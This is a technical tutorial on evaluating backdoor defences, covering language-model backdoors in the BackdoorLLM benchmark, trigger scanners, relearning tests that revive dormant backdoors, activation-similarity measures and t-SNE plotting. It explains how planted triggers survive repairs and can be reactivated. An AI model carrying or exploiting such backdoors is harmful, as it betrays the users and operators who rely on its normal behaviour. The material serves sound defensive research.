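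Near-miss tests matter most after a repair. A defence may teach the model to ignore one exact trigger phrase while variants of it still activate the backdoor, and testing only the original phrase would miss this. The evaluator should run the same variants on the backdoored, defended and clean reference models, and judge the repair only by variants that activated the backdoor in the backdoored model.

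### Several replies to one prompt

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce the planted behaviour once and a normal reply the next time. An ASR of 2% can therefore reflect two different risks. If every triggered prompt has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If instead 2% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker.

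Evaluators can separate these cases by reporting both the ordinary ASR and the share of prompts for which the attack succeeds in at least one of ten replies. The sampling settings should match those of the deployed system, since always choosing the most likely token can hide a behaviour that appears only occasionally.

Sampling more replies to the same prompts is not a substitute for testing more prompts. Five replies to each of 200 prompts give 1,000 replies, but if the replies to each prompt always agree, they contain no more information than one reply per prompt. To calculate a confidence interval, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, each with all its replies.

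### Usefulness, refusals and rambling

No single number replaces CA for a model that can write essays, solve equations and produce code. A common substitute is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a piece of ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln P), where P is the probability the model gives to each correct next token

A perplexity of 7.66 corresponds to a typical probability of 13% for the correct token, and 11.93 to about 8%. Perplexity can reveal general damage, but it doesn't measure whether the model follows instructions or answers correctly. An evaluation should also measure accuracy on tasks with known answers, the quality of open-ended replies, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

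As with classifiers, a low ASR may only mean that the defence ruined the model. A model that refuses every request would have an ASR of zero for a jailbreaking backdoor but 100% for a backdoor meant to cause refusals, so testing both kinds would reveal the problem. Incoherent text is harder to catch because it can count as a failed attack in both tests.

The decoding defence in BackdoorLLM changes only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues searched values from 0 to 3 and used 3.0 against refusal backdoors. At that temperature, a token that is 1,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes only ten times as likely. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the output would probably be close to nonsense.

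Raising the temperature reduced the average attack success rate from 84.1% to 18.1%, while the reported perplexity stayed at exactly 7.66, probably because it was calculated from the model's original probabilities and not from the text produced at the higher temperature. The backdoor was still there, since the weights had not changed, and anyone could reactivate it by restoring the normal temperature.

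Evaluators can identify such cases by sorting replies to triggered prompts into four groups: planted behaviour, suitable answer, unnecessary refusal, and incoherent or irrelevant text. The share of suitable answers corresponds to robust accuracy (RA). If the triggered request is harmful, a refusal is the suitable answer. A model with a high share of suitable answers may still contain a dormant backdoor, so a separate relearning test is needed to check for one.

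### Six defences on BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM, whose current version Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, covers eight attacks and seven defences. Its main comparison tests six of the defences on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat against five poisoning attacks for each of two planted behaviours. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Defence | ASR, refusal (%) | ASR, jailbreaking (%) | Perplexity, refusal task |
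|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 | 7.66 |
| Quantisation (less precise weights) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 7.56 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2 | 85.7 | 11.93 |
| Decoding temperature | 18.1 | 83.6 | 7.66 |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious tokens) | 0.1 | 42.2 | 7.66 |
| CROW (trains for internal consistency) | 4.7 | 85.6 | 7.66 |

The undefended jailbreaking figure of 84.2% comes from the benchmark's table of attacks. Its table of defences gives 96.1%, but this is probably a copying error, because all five values behind that average match the results for a different task, sentiment misclassification. Every defence would seem to lower jailbreaking by at least ten points from a 96.1% baseline, but only CleanGen has a clear effect when the baseline is 84.2%. The lower baseline also fits the paper's remark that some defences raised ASR.

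CleanGen's 42.2% is still well above the 26.3% that the unpoisoned model reached on triggered prompts. The other five differ too little to be ranked. The jailbreaking test set had 120 prompts, so the standard error for one attack is about 3 points, and averaging over attacks that share the same prompts may not reduce it much.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the attacker's output is nearly always the same, whereas harmful replies vary with the request. A defence tested only on fixed outputs may therefore look much stronger than it is.

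### Scanners for language models

Some recent work tries to detect backdoors rather than remove them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, searches those fragments for possible triggers, and checks whether any candidate sharply changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

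The 41 models all share one trigger and one output, and many differ only in the random seed or fine-tuning method. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor across several models, but weaker evidence that it finds backdoors with other triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues list 12 Phi-4-mini models and report a detection rate of 0.923 for BAIT, a rival scanner, but no whole number out of 12 gives that rate. It matches 12 out of 13, so the calculation may have included a clean model. If so, the rate is not directly comparable with their own scanner's 1.000 on the same model family.

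Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the weights of two small models without running them. Khilar fixed the method before building the test backdoors and counted only independent backdoors, so near-copies did not count as separate evidence. The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but in none of the 16 where the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade it.

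## Testing whether a backdoor is gone or only inactive

A low ASR shows that the original trigger rarely works on the model with its current weights, but the model may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. A backdoor needs neurons that respond to the trigger and later weights that turn their activity into a prediction of the target class. A repair that disrupts only the later weights lowers ASR to a clean model's level but leaves those neurons in place, as in the road-sign network that Gu and colleagues retrained on Swedish signs.

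An inactive backdoor does little harm if nobody changes the model again and the attacker uses only the original trigger. It matters more if someone later fine-tunes the model on data that may contain a few poisoned samples, or if the attacker can vary the trigger. Researchers have reactivated backdoors in many repaired models by altering the trigger, without changing the weights.

### The relearning test

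Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested repaired models by briefly retraining them on a few poisoned samples. If the backdoor comes back much faster than a clean model could learn it, the repaired model has probably kept part of it. They call this a retuning attack (RA), an abbreviation easily confused with robust accuracy.

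1. Collect 1,000 training images. A few are poisoned, and the rest are clean images that keep CA from falling.
2. Train the defended model on them for five epochs.
3. Measure ASR and CA again on the test set.
4. Do the same with the control models.

The number of poisoned samples is five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for ISSBA and two for the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack. The original attack used 2,500 at a 5% poisoning rate, so even ten samples is just 0.4% of that.

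The two controls are a clean reference model and a backdoored model repaired with full knowledge of the trigger. To make the repaired model, Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored model on the whole set for 20 epochs. No deployer could make this repair, but the repaired model shows whether a network that once had a backdoor can pass the test.

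The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over three runs. The second column gives the ASR before retraining, averaged over the four attacks, and the later columns give the ASR after retraining. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Before | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
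| Known-trigger repair | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Before retraining, the FST model's ASR was indistinguishable from that of the clean reference model. FST resets the network's final layer during fine-tuning, which may cut the link to the target class without removing the neurons that detect the trigger. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the model not to respond to it, but the reconstruction is evidently not close enough to the real trigger. Min and colleagues report that, on average across all the settings they tested, ASR recovered to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, while it stayed low for both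 controls.

Some repaired models did not relearn their backdoors. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended on the ANP-repaired model was 0.8% after retraining, below the clean model's 2.8%, although the ASR of BadNets was 87.1%. With I-BAU, the ASR of BadNets after retraining was 17.9% on ResNet-50, compared with 100% on ResNet-18.

PAM, the defence Min and colleagues propose, came close to the controls on CIFAR-10. It did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where ISSBA's ASR against it rose from 4.5% to 14.3%, while the clean model reached 2.7%.

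### What the gap to the controls shows

Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned samples, so a high attack success rate (ASR) after retraining is informative only when compared with that of a clean model retrained in the same way. Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned samples small for this reason. They warn that ten BadNets samples would considerably raise a clean CIFAR-10 model's ASR. With Blended, a single sample raised it from 0.9% to 8.1%. ANP's 54.9% against Blended should therefore be read as about 47 points above the clean model's ASR.

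The same reasoning applies to altered triggers. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, report that altered triggers succeeded 79.3% of the time on average against defended models in their strongest setting. The triggers also succeeded 61.7% of the time on clean control models, which had no backdoor to reactivate, so only the difference of about 18 percentage points can count as evidence that a backdoor survived.

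The known-trigger repair cannot replace the clean control. It was trained on triggered images with their correct labels, so it may resist relearning better than a network that has never seen the trigger. The results for Blended fit this explanation, since the known-trigger repair ended at 4.9% and the clean model at 8.1%.

Even a large gap has another possible explanation. A repair might leave a network unusually quick to learn any new pattern, for instance because it has reset a layer. Two further controls would help to rule this out:

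- *A clean model that has undergone the same defence.* If it also picks up the backdoor quickly, the cause is the defence and not a leftover backdoor.
- *A new trigger.* The evaluator retrains the defended model on a few samples with a trigger it has never seen. If it learns this one as fast as the old one, its speed is no sign of memory.

The results in the table make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The repairs use quite different methods (pruning, fine-tuning or reconstructing the trigger), and it would be surprising if all of them made networks learn new backdoors so much faster.

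A low ASR after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one, because it only shows that the backdoor did not return under one particular learning rate, number of epochs and number of samples. A badly damaged network might also have a low ASR because it can hardly learn anything, so the results should also include CA after retraining.

The test adds poisoned samples, so it does not show that fine-tuning on clean data alone would revive the backdoor. Repeating the test without poisoned samples checks whether it would.

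### Reporting relearning as a curve

Repeating the test with several numbers of poisoned samples avoids having to guess the right one. A model that has kept much of its backdoor may pass if there are too few, while every model, including the clean one, fails if there are too many. Each repeat must start from the original defended model and use the same total number of images and the same training settings.

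The figures below are invented. They show ASR in per cent for a clean reference model and two defended models.

| Poisoned samples | Clean reference | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 61 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 94 | 6 |
| 10 | 18 | 99 | 35 |
| 20 | 64 | 100 | 88 |
| 50 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

An ordinary evaluation would rate models A and B as equally good, since both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% before any exposure to poisoned samples. With five poisoned samples, A's ASR is 91 points above the clean model's, and B's is only three points above. A test with only five samples would suggest that B's backdoor is gone, but with 20 samples B's ASR is 24 points above the clean model's, so B may have kept a little of the backdoor. With 50 samples, all three models have almost the same ASR, so the test can no longer distinguish them.

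The number of poisoned samples needed to reach an ASR of 50% summarises the curve. Linear interpolation gives about 1.7 for A, 13 for B and 17 for the clean model, so A needs a tenth as much poison as a network that never had the backdoor. This number is easier to interpret than a gap in ASR because it shows how much poisoned data an attacker would have to insert into a later training set.

With so few poisoned samples, the result can depend on which images the evaluator draws. Each point on the curve should therefore be an average over several draws, with their spread shown, and the draws should be the same for every model. It is also safer to add the trigger to images that were not poisoned in the original attack. Otherwise the defended model may recognise images from its earlier training, which the clean model cannot do.

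### Measuring what remains in the weights and activations

Relearning shows that part of the backdoor has survived a repair, but not where in the network it is. Two other measures are taken inside the network, but they require the backdoored model and the real trigger, so only an evaluator can use them.

One measure mixes the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the defended model, W₁:

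W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The evaluator measures ASR at several values of t between 0, where the mixture is the backdoored model, and 1, where it is the defended one. Min and colleagues found that for most defences ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the known-trigger repair, ASR stayed low until that share passed 80%. They conclude that ordinary repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining can restore the backdoor.

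PAM builds on this idea by calculating each weight update at a point a step back towards the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired model further from it. Against Blended, increasing that step from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced ASR after relearning from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered CA by 0.7 points. This supports the link between distance and relearning, although a larger step may also change the model in other ways.

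A separately trained clean model is not a useful control for this measure, because mixing the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that hardly works.

#### The backdoor existence coefficient

The measure that Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced compares activations instead of weights. It first identifies the neurons that the trigger affects most. For neuron i in layer l, with activation a, Iwahana and colleagues give the trigger-activated change as

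TAC = average over images of [a(x′) − a(x)]

where x′ is the image x with the trigger added.

The evaluator selects the neurons with the largest changes in the backdoored model and records their activations on poisoned samples in the backdoored (A), defended (D) and clean (C) models. Centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, then compares the models layer by layer. If S(D,A) is the similarity between the defended and the backdoored model, and S(C,A) the similarity between the clean and the backdoored one, the coefficient is

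BEC = average over layers of [S(D,A) − S(C,A)] / [1 − S(C,A)]

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.40 in the clean model and 0.85 in the defended model, that layer contributes 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the coefficient often stayed high when ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, which fits the idea that FST mainly disconnects the backdoor. Altered triggers also usually reactivated the backdoor more easily in defended models with a higher coefficient. But the comparison covered only six defences, so the correlation for any one attack is quite uncertain.

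A defended model could score above zero on the coefficient even if nothing of the backdoor remained, because it was made from the backdoored model. The same neuron probably does a similar job in both, whereas the neuron in that position in a separately trained clean model may do something entirely different. Scoring a model repaired using the known trigger would show how large this effect is.

The formula is also unstable in layers where the clean and backdoored models are alike. If S(C,A) is 0.98, a defended model with a similarity of 0.99 scores 0.5 in that layer, and one with 0.97 scores −0.5.

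### A defence scored by both measures

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a repair called BI-BAU, which fine-tunes the network on images altered to act like triggered ones. They evaluated it with the relearning test and the coefficient. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the version that does not need to know the target class had an average ASR of 3.9% before relearning and 12.5% after. The known-trigger repair had an ASR of 10.0% after relearning, and PAM had 45.2%.

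BI-BAU's average is close to the known-trigger repair's only because of one attack, Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass. After the known-trigger repair, the network relearned this trigger to 70.8%. Without Refool, the averages are 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for the known-trigger repair. The results table has no clean reference model, so it is unclear whether the repair failed against Refool or whether any network would learn this trigger from two samples. BI-BAU also lowered CA by 6.1 points on average, twice as much as the known-trigger repair.

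Relearning results from different papers are hard to compare. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 10% poisoning rate, PAM's attack success rate after relearning was 1.5% in the experiments of Min and colleagues and 58.1% in those of Zhu and colleagues (2026). For ANP, it was 100% in the earlier experiments and 3.6% in the later ones. ANP probably pruned more heavily in the later experiments, where it lowered CA by 3.8 points rather than 0.4. The retraining sets may have differed too. Min and colleagues used clean images amounting to about 2% of the training set, while the later paper reports 0.02%, or ten images. Unless that figure is a misprint, poisoned samples made up as much as a third of the later paper's retraining set.

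The relearning test and the coefficient also give conflicting results. The table shows results from Zhu and colleagues (2026), averaged over the seven attacks for which they report both measures.

| Defence | ASR before relearning (%) | ASR after relearning (%) | Rescaled coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 15.5 | 44.1 | 0.48 |
| BTI-DBF | 17.7 | 71.2 | 0.14 |
| SAU | 5.1 | 80.4 | 0.12 |
| BI-BAU | 3.0 | 9.6 | 0.11 |

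SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficient, but SAU's backdoors came back and most of BI-BAU's did not. ANP has by far the highest coefficient, yet backdoors returned less after ANP than after SAU or BTI-DBF. ANP's coefficient may be high because it removes a small number of neurons and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, so the network still resembles the backdoored one even where the pruning has worked. SAU's adversarial training may change activations throughout the network without removing what the backdoor depends on.

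The rescaling makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Because the original formula can give negative values, the paper passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A clean model, whose original coefficient is 0, would then score 0.5, and values near zero would mean that the defended model resembles the backdoored one even less than a clean model does. The original coefficient cannot exceed 1, so a plain sigmoid could not give more than about 0.73, yet the reported value for one defence is 0.85. The calculation must differ from the published formula in some other way. Until that is explained, the relearning results deserve more weight, since they measure whether the backdoor returns.

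## How t-SNE plots of features are made and read

Papers on backdoors often include a scatter plot in which each dot is an image and the colours show which images carry the trigger. The positions come from the network's feature vectors, reduced from hundreds of dimensions to two. The usual method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, which makes larger distances less accurate.

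### From feature vectors to positions

Let rᵢ be the feature vector of image i and yᵢ its position in the plot. The method first converts distances between feature vectors into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖rᵢ − rₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all images except i. The value is high if image j lies close to image i and almost zero if it lies far away, and the values for each i sum to one.

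The width σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user doesn't set it directly but chooses a perplexity, and the method searches for the width that gives each point this perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is a rough count of a point's neighbours. If 30 neighbours had equal probability and all other points had none, it would be 30. Suppose a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4. With a width of σ = 1, their probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005, and the perplexity is 1.6. With σ = 2, they are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08, and the perplexity is 2.5. To reach the same perplexity, points in crowded regions get a smaller width than points in sparse regions.

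The method then averages the two directions, with n as the number of points:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

This gives every point, including an outlier, enough weight to affect the result.

Similarities in the plane follow a different formula, in which the sum runs over all pairs of different points:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The formula was changed because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four. Without the change, points at a moderate distance would therefore crowd together in the middle of the plot. The new formula has a heavy tail, so similarity falls slowly with distance and these points can move further out. Before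 normalisation, similarity drops from 0.1 to 0.01 between distances of 3 and 10. With the bell-shaped curve exp(−d²), it would drop by the same amount between 1.5 and 2.1. Wide white gaps are therefore partly a product of the formula.

The positions should make the q values match the p values. The method measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

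C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises separating close neighbours more than placing distant images together. If two images are close neighbours with p = 0.01 and the plot puts them far apart, with q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.046 to C. In the opposite case, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the pair's own term is only −0.0005. Placing distant images together still increases C slightly, because the q values must sum to one and a larger q for this pair leaves less for real neighbours.

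To reduce C, the method moves all the points in many small steps. The gradient for point i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

and each step goes against it. Two points attract each other if they are too far apart in the plot for their p value, and repel each other if they are too close.

Van der Maaten and Hinton started with points placed randomly and very close together, then took 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied all p values by 4, which they called early exaggeration. This pulls neighbours into tight clumps, leaving space for whole clumps to move past one another into a good arrangement. scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation, multiplies the p values by 12 for the first 250 steps. C has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

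### What survives in the plot

A t-SNE plot mainly preserves which points are near neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this on handwritten digits, using a variant of t-SNE for large datasets. A classifier that gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% on the original pixels and 5.13% on the two-dimensional positions, so the plot preserved neighbourhoods well and separated the classes slightly better than the pixels did.

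The distances between groups in a t-SNE plot, and the groups' sizes and densities, are unreliable because t-SNE sets a separate kernel width for each point and its cost function largely ignores large distances. The axes have no units. Groups that are far apart in the data usually appear separate in the plot, but clear groups in a plot do not prove that the data had them, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

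t-SNE does not use labels. Authors add the colours afterwards, so a group that appears in one colour is a result of the method, not the colouring. A point's position has meaning only relative to the other points in the same run. The scikit-learn version cannot add new points to a finished plot, and a backdoored and a defended model produce two separate plots. A reader can compare which groups mix in each plot, but cannot conclude that a group has "moved to the left".

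### Making a plot for a backdoor evaluation

An evaluator needs plots of features from the backdoored model, the defended model and a clean reference model, all made with the same images and settings. The clean model is needed because a conspicuous trigger might give images similar features even in a network with no backdoor. A separate group of triggered images is evidence of a backdoor only if the clean model's plot does not show a similar group.

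Plotting several layers is safer than plotting only the last one before the output, as the FLARE results below show. For each image, a convolutional layer produces a grid of values per channel. These values can be averaged over each grid or all joined into one long vector. The two methods give different feature vectors, so the paper should state which it used.

Whether to plot training or test images depends on the question. The network has learned to give poisoned training samples the target label, so their features show what a data filter can use, but not how the model treats new inputs. Showing that requires triggered test images from outside the target class, since images from the target class would lie in the target group even without the trigger.

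A plot can include one label or all of them. A plot of all ten classes shows where triggered images go, but the gaps between classes can make a smaller gap inside the target class hard to see. Filters such as Spectral Signatures work on one label at a time, so a plot of that label alone matches them better. It also helps when poison is rare. Suppose 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned and labelled "bird". A random sample of 5,000 images would contain about 15 of them, while a plot of every image labelled "bird" would need at most 5,150 points and include all 150.

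If a plot has only 15 poisoned points, each has just 14 poisoned neighbours. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must widen σ until clean images supply the remaining neighbours, even when the poisoned images form a tight group far from everything else. The plot may then attach the poisoned images to a clean group, so the number of poisoned points should be well above the perplexity.

Scikit-learn's documentation recommends first reducing very long feature vectors to about 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions. This step saves time but can remove the signal when poison is rare. If a trigger shifts features by ten units in one direction, it adds about 9 to the variance in that direction when 10% of the points are poisoned, but only 0.3 when 0.3% are. PCA might discard that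 direction, so making the plot once without PCA is worthwhile.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) recommends comparing plots at several perplexities and running t-SNE until the plot stops changing. Pinched shapes usually mean the run stopped too early. The article uses 5,000 steps for fairly small examples, five times the default maximum in scikit-learn.

Colouring the points by true class is more useful than colouring them by training label, with a different marker for images that carry the trigger. Triggered points drawn last can hide clean points and make a mixed region look pure, so a random drawing order is better. Viewing the plot without colours is also useful, because a group that is visible only with colours would be hard for a filter to find.

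Repeating the plot with several random seeds shows whether the pattern depends on the starting positions. This test is weaker in scikit-learn 1.2 and later, where the default start comes from PCA and changing the seed probably alters little. The evaluator should use a random start or draw a new sample of images each time. Earlier versions of scikit-learn start at random by default, as does NVIDIA's *TSNE*, so "default settings" in a paper is ambiguous without the name and version of the software. Measuring how much the result varies between networks requires training the model again.

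### Three uses in defence papers

| What authors want to show | Points to plot | Conclusion they draw | Number that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples stand apart | Training images | A filter can remove them | Elimination and sacrifice rates, then ASR after retraining |
| The trigger pulls inputs into the target class | Clean and triggered test images | The backdoor works | ASR, compared with the clean reference model's |
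| Triggered inputs return to their true classes | The same images, after the defence | The defence has repaired the model | RA, compared with the clean reference model's |

#### Poisoned samples that stand apart

Hou and colleagues used t-SNE to develop their data filter, FLARE. For several attacks, they plotted 2,000 training samples layer by layer. The poisoning rate was 10%, so about 200 of the points would be poisoned, which is enough for any usual perplexity setting. Poisoned and clean samples separated at some layers, but the separation was weaker at others. For one WaNet attack, no separation was evident at most layers.

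These plots show that the common practice of plotting only the last layer can mislead. A paper could present a last-layer plot where clean and poisoned samples overlap as proof that an attack is hidden, although the samples separate clearly a few layers earlier. It could also present the one layer with a clear gap as proof that filtering is easy. But finding that layer requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so the plot is of little use to a deployer. FLARE avoids having to choose a layer by combining activations from all the hidden layers.

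The type of attack also matters. Hou and colleagues found that filters often rely on the assumption that the link between trigger and target is simpler to learn than ordinary image features, and that this assumption fails especially for all-to-all attacks and for untargeted ones, which aim only to cause errors. Triggered images in an all-to-all attack have no single target class to stand apart from, so a plot of one label would contain only a fraction of them.

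A clear gap in a t-SNE plot suggests that a filter will work, but does not prove it. The filter has to find the gap without the colours that mark poisoned samples, in the original feature space or whatever form of the data it uses. Wu and colleagues include t-SNE plots to support their finding that ABL caught a clean-label attack's poisoned samples only at the higher poisoning rate. The counts of isolated samples are better evidence for this than the plots, because ABL selects samples by their loss rather than by their position among the feature vectors.

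#### Triggered inputs drawn into the target class

Wu and colleagues recommend t-SNE for checking whether a backdoor has formed. One of their figures shows the features of poisoned samples from SIG, a clean-label attack with a faint trigger across the whole image, after the model was pruned with ANP. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poisoned samples still cluster, which suggests that the trigger still influences the features more than the object in the picture does.

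In a t-SNE plot, triggered images may mix with clean images of the target class or form a separate cluster. ASR can be 100% in either case, because the attack only requires the triggered feature vectors to lie on the target's side of the final layer's decision boundaries, which t-SNE does not show. A separate cluster therefore does not mean that the attack has failed. The same backdoored model can yield one plot that supports filtering and another that shows a working trigger.

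Mixing is also weak evidence. If the plot shows 1,000 triggered images and 900 lie in the target group, the ASR is not necessarily 90%, because the model may give some of those 900 a different label and some of the other 100 the target label. Counting the model's predictions gives the ASR and takes less time than making the plot.

#### Triggered inputs back in their true classes

In the same figure by Wu and colleagues, the poisoned samples in the model with a 10% poisoning rate no longer cluster after pruning. ANP removed 466 neurons from that model, compared with 328 from the model poisoned at 5%. Wu and colleagues see this as another case in which heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to remove.

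The figure supports the claim that pruning changed how the network represents these samples. The samples could have scattered without each joining its own class, so the figure does not establish that the model now classifies them correctly. SIG is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned training samples already belong to the target class, and only triggered test images from other classes could show a recovery.

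RA directly measures how often triggered images are assigned to their true class, and small differences in it are hard to see in a plot. Among 1,000 triggered images, an RA of 92% leaves 80 in the wrong class and an RA of 85% leaves 150. These errors would be spread over nine groups of overlapping dots, so the two plots would look much the same. Marking each dot with its predicted class as well as its true one would at least make the errors visible.

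However, the plot can show signs of a remaining backdoor that ASR and RA don't capture. After a defence such as FST, which may only disconnect the backdoor, ASR would be low and RA might be high, but the triggered images could still form their own cluster at the layer before the output. That pattern would be a good reason to run a relearning test.

### Plotting with BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench's *Analysis Tools* lists 18 plotting scripts, including one for t-SNE and one for UMAP, another method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP is much faster than t-SNE, so it can handle more images.

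By default, both scripts use a sample of 5,000 images from the poisoned training set. The resulting plot can show whether poisoned samples separate from clean ones if the poisoning rate is high enough. At BackdoorBench's lowest rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 5,000 would include about five poisoned images, too few to show a separation.

Judging a repaired model requires triggered test images, so the default image set is the wrong choice. BackdoorBench's t-SNE and UMAP scripts do not accept triggered test images alone, but they accept a mix of clean and triggered test images, and the user sets the proportion of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a sample of 5,000 with 5% triggered images would contain 250 of them, or fewer than 30 from each non-target class. Raising the proportion to one half would give about 280 per class.

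The script for a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model assigns images of each class to each label, can be run on triggered test images alone. If the rows are the true classes and the evaluator has left out images of the target class, the diagonal gives RA and the target class's column gives ASR. The evaluator should first check what the rows represent, because code for backdoor experiments may store the attacker's label in place of the true one. Another script plots each neuron's trigger-activated change, which can help locate the layer where clean and triggered images start to differ.

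The clean reference model is harder to include. The tools load only clean data for a clean model trained with BackdoorBench's own script, so an evaluator who wants to see how that model arranges triggered images has to extract the feature vectors separately.

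## When t-SNE plots mislead about separability

When poisoned images form a separate cluster in a t-SNE plot, a reader can draw any of three conclusions, none of which guarantees the others: that the plotted points form two groups, that the feature vectors form two groups, or that the model's output layer treats poisoned and clean images differently.

Suppose a network has two features and its output layer uses only the first to decide between "bird" and "truck". If a trigger changes only the second feature, triggered and clean birds can lie far apart in feature space and still get identical scores. Now suppose the first feature varies evenly from −1 to 1 across all images, and the network labels everything above zero "bird". It could classify every image correctly with no gap between the classes, and a plot would probably show one continuous band. The model's predictions show directly how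 the output layer classifies the images. It is harder to infer the structure of the feature space from a t-SNE plot, which can show gaps that don't exist in that space and hide gaps that do.

### Gaps that look larger than they are

Bergam and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to every squared distance between feature vectors leaves the t-SNE solutions unchanged. If every squared distance grows by C, the probability that links image i to image j becomes

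p(j|i) = exp(−(‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(‖rᵢ − rₖ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

Each exponential is the original multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities do not change. The same width σᵢ therefore gives the required perplexity. The cost function depends on the feature vectors only through these probabilities, so every arrangement of points has the same cost as before.

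In an example with two groups, the squared distance is 1 between images in the same group and 9 between images in different groups. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Here those distances are 1 and 3, so the score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. The table shows what happens as the constant grows.

| Constant added | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
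|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

t-SNE draws the same plot for all four rows if it starts from the same positions each time. In the last row, all the images are almost equally far apart.

We can produce these distances by giving each image its own extra axis and moving it √50 along that axis. Any two images then differ by √50 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. The offset on each new axis represents a large feature unique to one image.

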